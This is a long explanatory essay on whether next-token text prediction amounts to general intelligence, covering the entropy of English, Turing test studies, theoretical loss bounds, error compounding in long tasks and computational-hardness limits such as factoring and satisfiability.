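A model whose loss falls within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits may still have much to learn, because his player never had more than 100 letters of context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) gave four open models far longer stretches of text and measured how the loss changed with the amount of context. With 100 characters of context, the models' loss was within Shannon's bounds. On web text, it kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. As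 the context grew, the models became almost certain of a larger share of tokens. Poetry was harder to predict, and the loss on it seemed to level off.

A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so these curves don't show the entropy itself. Shannon thought the entropy approached a plateau at around 100 characters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fitted a curve that falls towards zero as the context grows, which would make each further character of a very long text almost completely predictable. Scheibner and colleagues' results are consistent with an eventual fall to zero, though a much slower one than the early data suggested.

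De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, fitted the same curves with a formula that does have a floor. The floor was 0.69 to 0.84 bits per character for web text and Wikipedia, and 1.20 for poetry. The fit is mostly very good, but at the longest contexts the losses of two of the four models keep falling after the formula has nearly flattened. So nobody knows the entropy of English text, or even whether it is the same for texts of every length. Shannon's numbers are for text without capitals or punctuation, which according to Mahoney add about a quarter of a bit per character for most good compressors, so a modern model's score on ordinary text is not directly comparable with them.

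### Three senses of "human-level"

If "human-level" means people's average log loss, text prediction is not AI-complete in either direction. GPT-2 small has a lower loss than people and is nowhere near generally intelligent, so human-level prediction doesn't imply general intelligence. The same comparison shows that general intelligence doesn't imply predicting text as well as GPT-2 small, since people don't. GPT-3 is an alternative example for anyone who distrusts the loss estimates for people. It made almost twice as many correct guesses as the players did, and few people thought that the GPT-3 of 2020 could do the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

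The players may have been rushed. Shlegeris and colleagues' most persistent players spent about half a minute on each token, while Cover and King's spent about four minutes on each letter. People would probably do better with more time and better tools, and no single number is the human loss. But this doesn't support the claim that human-level prediction implies general intelligence, because a model that beats hurried people isn't generally intelligent.

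A second meaning of "human-level" is that judges can't tell the predictor's conversation from a person's, which is the standard in Mahoney's argument. Some systems now meet it, at least in short conversations. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 people play 1,023 games. In each, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The percentages below show how often judges chose the machine:

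| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture. A published version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds 15-minute games, in which judges correctly identified GPT-5 as the machine only 41% of the time and Llama 44%. A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested whether a less widely spoken language and a local culture would give the machine away. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, so the model passed, though the sample was small.

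*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) got the opposite result. It set no time limit and followed Turing's original proposal, which compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. Judges saw through the man in 16 of 37 games and through the machine in 36 of 37. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that other machines passed because of short time limits. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since game length had no significant effect on accuracy in their own data, and machines also passed in the 15-minute games. A simpler explanation is that this study used an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, with a different prompt.

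Passing such a test is weak evidence of general intelligence. Judges in Jones and Bergen's games relied more on style and small talk than on tests of reasoning. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen says the machines won partly by making the mistakes a person would make, and that the test is "increasingly" measuring "humanlikeness". Mahoney's argument requires a much more demanding judge, who can ask about anything for as long as they like, because only such a judge would require the machine to be able to do whatever the person can do.

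General intelligence doesn't imply the ability to talk like a person either. A nonhuman general intelligence might not be able to, or might not try to. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge without the persona and still failed to pass. An intelligent machine could also be recognized as a machine because its answers were too good, for example if it answered a question about the eighteenth-century Spanish navy in two seconds.

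The third meaning suits the forward direction best. It counts a predictor as human-level if it matches people on the predictions that need thought, such as the name of the murderer in Sutskever's detective novel or the hidden symbol in Williamson's proof. An early attempt to isolate such predictions is LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without following the broader context. OpenAI put human perplexity on it at about 1 to 2, compared with 3 for GPT-3, so people seemed to be ahead there even though they were well behind on ordinary web text. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that OpenAI gave no source for the human figure and probably made an educated guess. They also mention that some people still beat the models of the time on MATH, a set of competition problems.

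A system that matched people on every prediction of this kind, including those about unfamiliar problems, would meet most of the definition of general intelligence, at least for tasks that people can pose as text. But somebody has to decide which predictions need thought. Log loss was attractive because it measures intelligence with a single number that nobody has to interpret. Once researchers pick out the difficult words by hand, they are writing an intelligence test in the form of a prediction test, and they again face all the old disagreements about what to include.

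The reverse claim, that general intelligence implies human-level text prediction, is closer to true in this third sense but needs a qualification. Solving a problem is different from predicting what somebody will write about it. A brilliant mathematician who had never met a human might find the proof and still not guess that the author calls the point x. To predict text as well as people do, a general intelligence also needs to know human language and habits, which it can only learn from people or their writing.

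### Building a predictor instead of being one

Mahoney's view suggests one way to defend the claim that general intelligence implies skill at text prediction. He argues that people must implicitly know the probabilities of text, even though they can't state them, because what they say and write follows those probabilities by definition. If so, a general intelligence already contains a good predictor and only needs help turning what it knows into explicit probabilities. Shannon's game gives a little of that help, since the player only ranks the letters and the statistician works out the probabilities from how often each guess is right.

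But the probabilities of text depend on how millions of people write, and each person writes like only one of them. A chemist's own writing habits are a poor guide to how a teenager reviews a video game. The chemist may have read some of these reviews, but remembers far fewer names, phrases and formats than a language model does. Better ways of asking people for predictions would probably improve their scores, and might close much of the gap on whole words, but they can't give people knowledge they lack.

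A better repair is to say that a general intelligence could *build* a good predictor. Researchers who would themselves guess about three tokens in ten correctly have built models that guess more than half. This version of the reverse direction is true of humanity, given enough text, computers and time. It is not true of one person working by hand, since the work took many people decades. An equally capable intelligence couldn't do it at all without a large collection of human writing.

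The repaired claim is also rather weak. People have built machines that beat them at chess and arithmetic, so by this standard a general intelligence can "do" almost any task that people have automated. The claim supplies the second half of AI-completeness, that general intelligence implies skill at text prediction, but it isn't specific to text. It also doesn't imply that a near-perfect predictor is possible, since the models built so far show only that a predictor can beat human guessers by a wide margin.

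## Is a small average prediction error enough?

A very good predictor has a low excess loss only on average, but that average limits how badly it can do on any one kind of token, because excess loss is never negative and gains elsewhere can't cancel it. If the average over all text is δ and one kind of token makes up a fraction f of the text, the average for that kind is at most δ/f. This limit is zero for a perfect predictor, which has no excess loss on any kind of text. But if the tokens that matter are rare enough, δ/f is large even for an excellent model, and the model could fail on nearly all of them.

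### Rare tokens that need thought

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen compares a model that always gets gendered pronouns right with one that picks "he" or "she" at random. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", any reader would notice if "she" were replaced with "he". The random model's prediction error is one bit higher at the pronoun, which averages to 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Branwen puts the gap at under 0.02. Longer-range mistakes, such as treating a dead person as alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

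Suppose that one token in 10,000 requires a hard inference, like the murderer's name in Sutskever's detective novel. If there are eight suspects, a shallow model that guesses evenly among them loses 3 bits on that token, while a model that can infer the answer loses almost nothing. If the models are otherwise identical, their average losses differ by only 0.0003 bits per token. The shallow model could make up the difference by assigning the correct token a 0.02% higher probability everywhere else, for instance 50.01% instead of 50%. Two models can therefore have the same average loss even though only one of them can make the hard inference.

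We also can't tell from a model's loss whether it has captured those last 0.0003 bits per token, because the entropy of English is uncertain by at least a tenth of a bit per character. At roughly four characters per token, this is more than a thousand times the gap between the two models.

Branwen draws two opposite lessons from such numbers. He himself thinks the last bits are the "deepest" and so the most worth pursuing. He compares them to human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it, and people differ mainly in rare and unfamiliar choices, where one mistake can land somebody in prison. A tiny improvement in the average matters a great deal if it comes in those choices. But he also lists, among his reasons for doubt, that the training signal from such cases may be too weak to learn from amid everything else a model could improve.

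Small average gains add up over a large training set, though. A trillion tokens of training text would contain 100 million of these hard tokens, and predicting them correctly would save 300 million bits. A method for solving them would therefore reduce the total compressed size even if the method itself took 37 megabytes to write down. That leaves plenty of room for a reasoning procedure, provided that one procedure works for most of the cases. If each hard token needed its own trick, no trick could save more than 3 bits, and there would be nothing general to learn.

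Branwen makes a similar distinction. A model can practise common problems until it has a separate routine for each, and can do little with very rare ones except memorise the answers. Flexible thinking helps with the problems in between, which resemble each other but not too closely. So the case for eliminating the last bits of prediction error depends on how varied the text is and whether the network has spare capacity. A small network will use its capacity for whatever saves the most bits, which may well be learning how surnames are spelled.

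### What a low loss guarantees

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) worked out how much follows from a low average loss. Their central idea is a distinguisher, a test that reads the text so far and the next k tokens, then returns 0 or 1. It might return 1 if the next 100 tokens contain an arithmetic mistake or bring a dead character back to life.

To find a distinguisher's advantage, one stops a real document at a random point, has the model write the next k tokens and records how often the distinguisher returns 1. Then one subtracts how often it returns 1 for the tokens that really came next. If it flags 12% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.1. The advantage obeys a simple bound, where δ is the model's excess loss per token:

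advantage ≤ √(kδ/2)

Here δ is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof has three steps:

1. No test can separate two sources by more than their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the excess loss over the whole stretch.
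3. By the chain rule, the excess loss over k tokens is the sum of the k individual ones, so on average it is at most kδ.

An excess loss of 2 × 0.1²/100 = 0.0002 nats per token is enough to keep every distinguisher's advantage below 0.1 over 100 tokens. For 10,000 tokens, the figure is 0.000002. These targets are demanding, but a model that meets them can't have any common fault, whether in grammar, arithmetic or plot.

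A model with a small average error can still have rare flaws. An excess loss of 0.0002 nats is about 0.0003 bits, which happens to be the excess loss of the shallow model that can't solve murders. Only about one in 100 stretches of 100 tokens contains a murderer's name, and the model gets seven out of eight of those names wrong. So even a distinguisher that always knows the murderer has an advantage of just 0.009. But the guarantee is an average over openings drawn from the same source as the training text. A user who asks only about murders draws from a different source and will find the model wrong seven times out of eight.

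Nobody can check directly that δ is small enough, since that would require knowing the entropy. Cao and Vempala's main theorem avoids this problem with a technique called boosting. Suppose a distinguisher flags 10% of a model's 100-token continuations and none of the real ones. One can then multiply the probability of every flagged continuation by e^−0.1, or about 0.905, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The flagged share falls from 10% to 9.1%, and the remaining continuations, which include all the real text, become about 1% more likely, which lowers the loss on real text.

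In general, a distinguisher with advantage α can be used to lower the loss by at least α²/4k nats per token. The method adjusts consecutive blocks of k tokens, because overlapping blocks would interfere with each other. Cao and Vempala show that a slightly larger network can contain the original network, the distinguisher and the correction. Suppose that going from the best possible network of one size to the best of the next size up lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k. Then no distinguisher up to a given size can have an advantage above ε against the smaller network, because building it into the larger one would have lowered the loss by more than that. This result doesn't require finding a distinguisher or knowing what kinds of fault to look for.

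The loss can't keep falling by that much forever. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that guesses uniformly has a loss of 10.8 nats. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, each large drop is at least 0.000025 nats, so at most about 430,000 can occur. Picking the starting size at random from a range ten times as long gives a 90% chance that the first two networks are enough. The required network size grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the distinguisher, and it doesn't depend on the length of the document.

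The theorem differs from practice in three ways. It covers recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, rather than transformers. It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss for its size, which nobody can guarantee. It also measures that loss on the whole distribution of text, while real training uses a finite sample. This last difference can matter more when models read further back. In experiments on short stories, Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, found that longer contexts usually lowered the loss on training text more than on new text.

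The biggest obstacle is running time. To make the correction, the network adds up probabilities over every possible continuation of k tokens. With 50,000 tokens and k = 100, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations, and the theorem's limit on running time grows at least exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think a slowdown of this kind is unavoidable, because a small distinguisher can check a list of prime factors that no known efficient method could have produced. Their result is good evidence that log loss is the right thing to minimize, but much weaker evidence that a network anyone can train and run will reach a low enough loss.

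### Do errors pile up?

Cao and Vempala's distinguishers judge only the first k tokens after a genuine opening. In a long answer, most of the text that a model reads is its own, including any mistakes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and at the time Meta's chief AI scientist, made this the basis of a well-known argument against language models. He presented it at New York University in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on those before it.) If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then:

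P(an answer of n tokens is correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In seminar materials quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun says the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

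The algebra is right, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it assumes every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption" but still expects errors to accumulate exponentially. When Fridman asked whether a model might recover because the truth is well represented in its training text, LeCun said no. He argued that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that these questions are a tiny part of all possible prompts, and an unusual prompt will make the model produce nonsense.

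The LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* includes a version of the argument that doesn't need errors to be independent. Any fixed difference per token between a model and real text adds up, so a long enough text by the model will be exponentially less likely than a typical human one. This is true of every imperfect model. But another participant replies that an answer has to make sense, not be a likely piece of human writing. A model that used slightly too many semicolons would drift from real text in this way without making a mistake.

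The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three. Models can write out a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer, and in it they sometimes reach a wrong result, notice and correct it. Miranda suggests a rival formula with two states, on track and off track. Let e be the chance of leaving the track at each step and r the chance of getting back on. In the long run the model is on track for this share of the time:

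r / (e + r)

If e is 1% and r is 10%, the share is 91%, however long the text. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero. Checking also helps. If a program that verifies proofs or runs code catches 99% of wrong steps and the model retries them, an error rate of 1% falls to roughly 0.01%. The number of steps the model can complete half the time then rises from about 70 to about 7,000.

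Whether a pure text predictor learns to repair its errors depends on the kind of text. One participant in the LessWrong discussion expects generated text to stay grammatical indefinitely, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct sentences. Scientific papers should be harder, since scientists rarely publish their wrong turns, so a model has few examples of how to recover from one.

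### Evidence from long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how accurately models carry out a simple task over many steps. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

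The errors were not independent. Each mistake made further mistakes more likely, which is worse than LeCun's formula allows. Accuracy at each step fell as the task went on, partly because the text was getting longer and partly because it already contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by editing the history. With the length held constant, the models did worse at turn 100 when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Larger models handled length better, but they did not handle the wrong answers better.

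This is also what a good text predictor should do. If a page of sums is full of mistakes, the next sum will probably be wrong too, and a perfect predictor would give a wrong answer a high probability. Lowering the loss may not fix this problem, because the model is already predicting correctly and the user wants the correct answer instead. In the experiment, further training fixed it. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training steers models toward completing the task successfully rather than continuing the pattern. But these versions also weren't shown their own earlier reasoning, which may have helped.

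When models had to add many numbers in a single turn, written reasoning made a huge difference. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result would mean about one fatal error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues also turn the formula round to find the number of steps H that a model with accuracy p per step can complete with probability s:

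H = ln s / ln p

If each step is correct with probability p, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without error at p = 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. So even if LeCun's assumptions held, they wouldn't set a fixed limit on task length. Each tenfold cut in the error rate would make feasible tasks about ten times as long, and an improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show up in an average.

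Adding numbers is a very artificial task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses more realistic tasks, mostly in software engineering, and rates each by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks.

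In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exact horizons depend on how one estimates the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling times barely changed. If a model writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula implies about seven fatal errors per million tokens. More plausibly, the model makes many more errors than that and repairs most of them.

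The pattern of failures doesn't fit the formula well either. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips had given it a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have solved only about one task in 64 all six times. Its failures evidently depended much more on which task it was doing than on random slips.

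Task length alone is also a poor guide to difficulty for AI over part of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30. If the chance of failure per minute of work were constant, difficulty would rise steadily.

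These results refute the claim that token-by-token writing must collapse as answers get longer. They don't show that a low prediction error is enough, because these systems have also been trained heavily by reward and can run their code to see whether it works. Results are weaker on tasks whose solutions can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This would fit the view that long tasks depend on catching errors, although it may simply be that developers find it easier to train models on problems with checkable answers. Brown University (2026) reported in April that LeCun still regards language models as essentially a dead end and wants systems to learn from video, audio and scientific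 data as well.

### When the model can't match its source

In some circumstances, however, errors provably grow with length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier result about a case where they do not. If some setting of the network would reproduce the source of the text exactly, then training on log loss with enough data finds a model whose whole outputs are close to the source's. How close depends on the number of training texts and the number of candidate models, but not on the length of the texts.

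The guarantee fails for real networks because none can reproduce human writing exactly. Suppose, for example, that training on log loss has to choose between two models of 1,000-token documents. Model A is perfect except on one document in 10,000, say those in a language it can't represent, where it loses an extra 10 bits on every token. Its average excess loss is 0.001 bits per token. Model B is very slightly wrong everywhere, but its average excess loss is only 0.0009 bits per token, so training picks B.

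A is much better than B for writing documents. Its only fault is that it never produces the rare kind, which affects one document in 10,000 regardless of length. B's small errors add up to 0.9 bits over 1,000 tokens and 9 bits over 10,000, enough for an ideal judge to nearly always tell its documents from real ones. But log loss penalizes A heavily for assigning rare documents very low probability, even though A would rarely go wrong in writing its own.

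Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this growth is partly unavoidable. In the worst case, any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can produce an error larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to the text's length. Methods that compare whole texts can avoid this, so the training data contains enough information, but the known method of that kind is impractical. Even for a simple class of models, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can do very much better. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often real text behaves like the example.

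### A shortcut that training teaches

LeCun's argument is about what happens when a model writes. In 2024 Bachmann and Nagarajan described a failure that begins earlier, in training. Their task uses a star-shaped map, with several arms leading out from a centre. The model is given the map's links in jumbled order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to list the points on the path from the centre to the goal.

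Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to choose the right arm by looking ahead or by tracing the route back from the goal. After that, each point has just one link leading onward. Models are ordinarily trained by teacher forcing, which means they predict each token after seeing the correct ones before it. So for every step but the first, the model can follow the next link without knowing where the goal is. It quickly learns this shortcut, and from then on it could learn to plan only from the first step.

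Suppose five arms have 50 points each. A model that has learned only the shortcut guesses the first point, with a 20% chance of being right, and gets the other 49 correct. Given the right path so far, it predicts 98.4% of the points correctly on average, but it finds the goal only one time in five. According to the summary of the results in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025), models that reached 100% accuracy in training failed completely on new maps of the same kind. Bachmann and Nagarajan named the effect after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

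This is a problem of learning, and it doesn't contradict the claim that perfect prediction requires planning, since a perfect predictor would get the first step right. But a model may not learn to predict one hard token without intermediate steps to learn from, even when the text contains thousands of problems of the same kind. If the examples instead listed each path backwards from the goal, every step would have only one possible continuation, and the model could learn the task without looking ahead. A model could also trace the path backwards in written reasoning before answering, if something in its training had taught it to.

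Researchers have tried to train models to predict or plan beyond the next token. Wyatt and colleagues describe models that predict several future tokens at once, such as DeepSeek-V3, and others that make a plan before writing. They also cite evidence that ordinary next-token training produces some foresight. One experiment used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. From its internal activity, researchers could identify the next token and, fairly accurately, the tokens two or three places ahead, though that is well short of the end of a 50-point path.

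## Can any feasible machine compute what the text requires?

Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed on the star-shaped maps even though a short program can trace the path back from the goal. Some other texts, which people can write in seconds, are hard to predict because of the computation required. The right probabilities exist, but as far as anyone knows, no feasible machine can compute them, however well it has learned.

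### Easy to write, hard to predict

Suppose a writer picks two prime numbers, 7,907 and 7,919, multiplies them and types "The prime factors of 62615533 are 7907 × 7919". A predictor reads from left to right, so when it reaches "are" it has only the product and must find the factors. The simplest way is to try dividing by each prime in turn, and 7,907 is the 999th. If the primes have 300 digits each, the writer's computer can still multiply them in a moment, but the predictor would have to try more than 10²⁹⁶ primes this way. Much faster methods exist, but no published one could factor such a number in a reasonable time on today's computers.

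A perfect predictor loses nothing on the factors, because the product determines them. A machine that can't factor has to spread its probability over all the 300-digit primes, so it loses nearly 1,000 bits on the first factor. It loses nothing on the second, which it can find by division. The task is hard only because the text gives the factors after the product, even though the writer chose them first. If the factors came first, the predictor would only have to multiply them.

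People can't factor such numbers either, so perfect text prediction takes more than human intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky relies on this asymmetry when he claims that predicting a text can take more intelligence than its authors had. Human-level intelligence therefore doesn't imply perfect prediction, because it couldn't predict these texts or, if factoring is as hard as it seems, build a machine that could. In Yampolskiy's terms, perfect text prediction would be AI-hard but not AI-complete.

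Cao and Vempala's main theorem avoids this obstacle only by allowing the network an enormous running time. In an appendix, they turn the example into a proof. Their texts are n characters long, and each gives a number followed by its two prime factors, which are random primes of n/4 digits. A program that chooses the primes first can produce exactly these texts in polynomial time. Cao and Vempala then assume that, for large enough primes, no polynomial-time algorithm can factor the product more than 1% of the time. It follows that for large n, the output of any efficient next-token predictor is at a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the real texts, because the real factors are always right and a model that got them right much more than 1% of the time would be a factoring algorithm.

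Mazor and colleagues separated compression from prediction using a file of random-looking digits followed by their password. This file is hard to predict for a similar reason, and the example relies on one-way functions. Conversely, they point out that if one-way functions don't exist (not even ones that are hard to reverse only at infinitely many input lengths), then any text that an efficient program can write has an efficient predictor that comes close to the ideal. Writing would then be no easier than predicting, up to a polynomial factor, and modern cryptography would be insecure. So whether easily written text can be infeasible to predict is the same question as whether one-way functions exist.

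### Texts that no compact model can predict

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) uses an example based on satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Each text in the example is a formula followed by a solution. For instance, "(A or not B) and (B or C)" could be followed by 101, which makes A and C true and B false. Anyone can check such a text quickly by substituting the values into the formula.

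Predicting it is much harder. Any formula F can be turned into a new formula by adding a variable X in front and requiring that either X is true and F holds, or X and all the other variables are false. The new formula always has a solution, because making every variable false works. But a solution can start with 1, meaning that X is true, only if F has a solution. The correct probability of a 1 after the new formula is therefore above zero if F is satisfiable and exactly zero if it isn't. A predictor that gets this probability right has determined whether F is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem, in a single step.

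The proof places no limit on the data or computing used to find the model's parameters. The number of parameters can grow with the length of the text, but only polynomially. Lin and colleagues assume that NP-complete problems stay hard even for a machine with that much precomputed help. Under that assumption, no such model can give these texts the right probabilities, or even assign non-zero probability to all the possible texts and zero to the impossible ones. They also prove that for some sources of text, no compact model can keep its next-symbol probabilities within any constant factor of the true ones, even where the true ones are above zero.

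A machine can still *write* these texts if it can draft privately first. For example, it could pick a solution, build a formula that the solution satisfies, and then print the formula and the solution. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden symbols give a model this extra power, but only if they come before the visible text. But the probability of any particular text then becomes hard to compute, because many different drafts could have led to it.

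So drafting helps a machine produce its own text more than it helps the machine predict someone else's, and the argument for general intelligence depends on prediction. When a user asks for the factors of a number, the user has already chosen the number, so the machine can't start by picking primes and multiplying them.

Generating many candidates and checking each one is another way round the problem. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, consider a model that writes a puzzle and then a proposed solution, with a filter that keeps only the correct ones. Discarding failures until one passes gives exactly the right distribution, but it is slow when correct solutions are rare. They prove that if P ≠ NP, there are cases where no efficient next-token model can match the filtered distribution directly. (P is the class of problems that a machine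 can solve in polynomial time, and P ≠ NP means that some problems in NP are not among them.)

Some questions about text would remain infeasible to answer even with a fast, perfect next-token predictor. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) describes a model that writes random zeros and ones as a proposed solution to a formula. The model stops if the solution is correct, and otherwise adds one of two extra symbols at random before stopping. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, but each correct solution is twice as likely as any complete text containing a wrong one, so finding the most likely complete text means solving the formula. Sampling exactly from the texts that end in a required way is even harder in general. Getting a proof from a predictor by fixing the theorem at the end and asking for the most likely middle may therefore be infeasible.

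### Do the assumptions still hold?

All four results rest on unproved assumptions about what is hard to compute.

| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Vempala | Efficient algorithms almost never factor products of large random primes | No public method contradicts it, but a large quantum computer would |
| Mazor and colleagues | One-way functions exist | Open; would imply P ≠ NP |
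| Lin and colleagues | NP-complete problems stay hard even with a polynomial amount of precomputed help | Open; would imply P ≠ NP |
| Kim and colleagues | P ≠ NP | Open |

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has only three terms. None of the results in the table used this hypothesis. They need only the weaker claim that the time grows faster than any polynomial, which can be true without exponential growth. With n variables, for example, a running time of 2^(n/log₂ n) is far below 2ⁿ but eventually overtakes every polynomial. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more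 than 10^10,000 variables. The refutation is still a reason to be less sure of the remaining assumptions, since many theorists had trusted this one too.

Factoring is the most vulnerable of them. Nobody has shown that it is NP-hard, so it could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP. Shor's algorithm already factors in polynomial time but needs a quantum computer that nobody has built. In late November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had unpublished results relevant to codebreaking. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes how this grew into a rumour that an AI had found a fast way to factor. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of such a method. One likely source of the rumour was a set of papers from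 Google. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) that the papers only prove how long the best existing method takes.

If somebody published a fast factoring algorithm, a predictor could use it and the text about primes would become easy to predict, but Lin and colleagues' formulas would be as hard as before.

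### A fixed amount of work per token

Besides posing hard problems, text mostly records results and leaves out the work behind them. A mathematician may write "it follows that", go for a walk, and finish the sentence the next morning, but the page doesn't show the gap. A model that predicts the next word has to produce in one step a result that took the mathematician a day.

Today's transformer models pass their input through a fixed number of layers to predict each token. Each layer can draw on all the earlier tokens at once, so a longer text requires more arithmetic but no more sequential steps. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that if the network stores numbers with limited precision, one pass can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates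 can take a majority vote of their inputs.

TC⁰ includes multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. It probably doesn't include tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long series of swaps. People find this easy because they can follow the swaps one at a time. A transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to combine all the swaps in a fixed number of steps, which most theorists believe is impossible. A deeper network can handle more swaps, but any given network would still fail on a long enough series.

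Chain of thought removes this limit by letting the model write down where the ball is after each swap and read it back. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how many steps the model can write. If the number of steps grows logarithmically with the input's length, the model gains very little. If it grows linearly, the model can follow the cups. If it grows polynomially, transformers with a small change to their architecture can solve exactly the problems in P.

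Written text can serve as a computer's memory. *PENCIL* (2025) shows that a next-token generator can run any Turing machine by writing one token per step to record the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. But chain of thought doesn't make perfect prediction feasible. A polynomial number of steps still takes only polynomial time, so factoring and satisfiability remain as hard as before.

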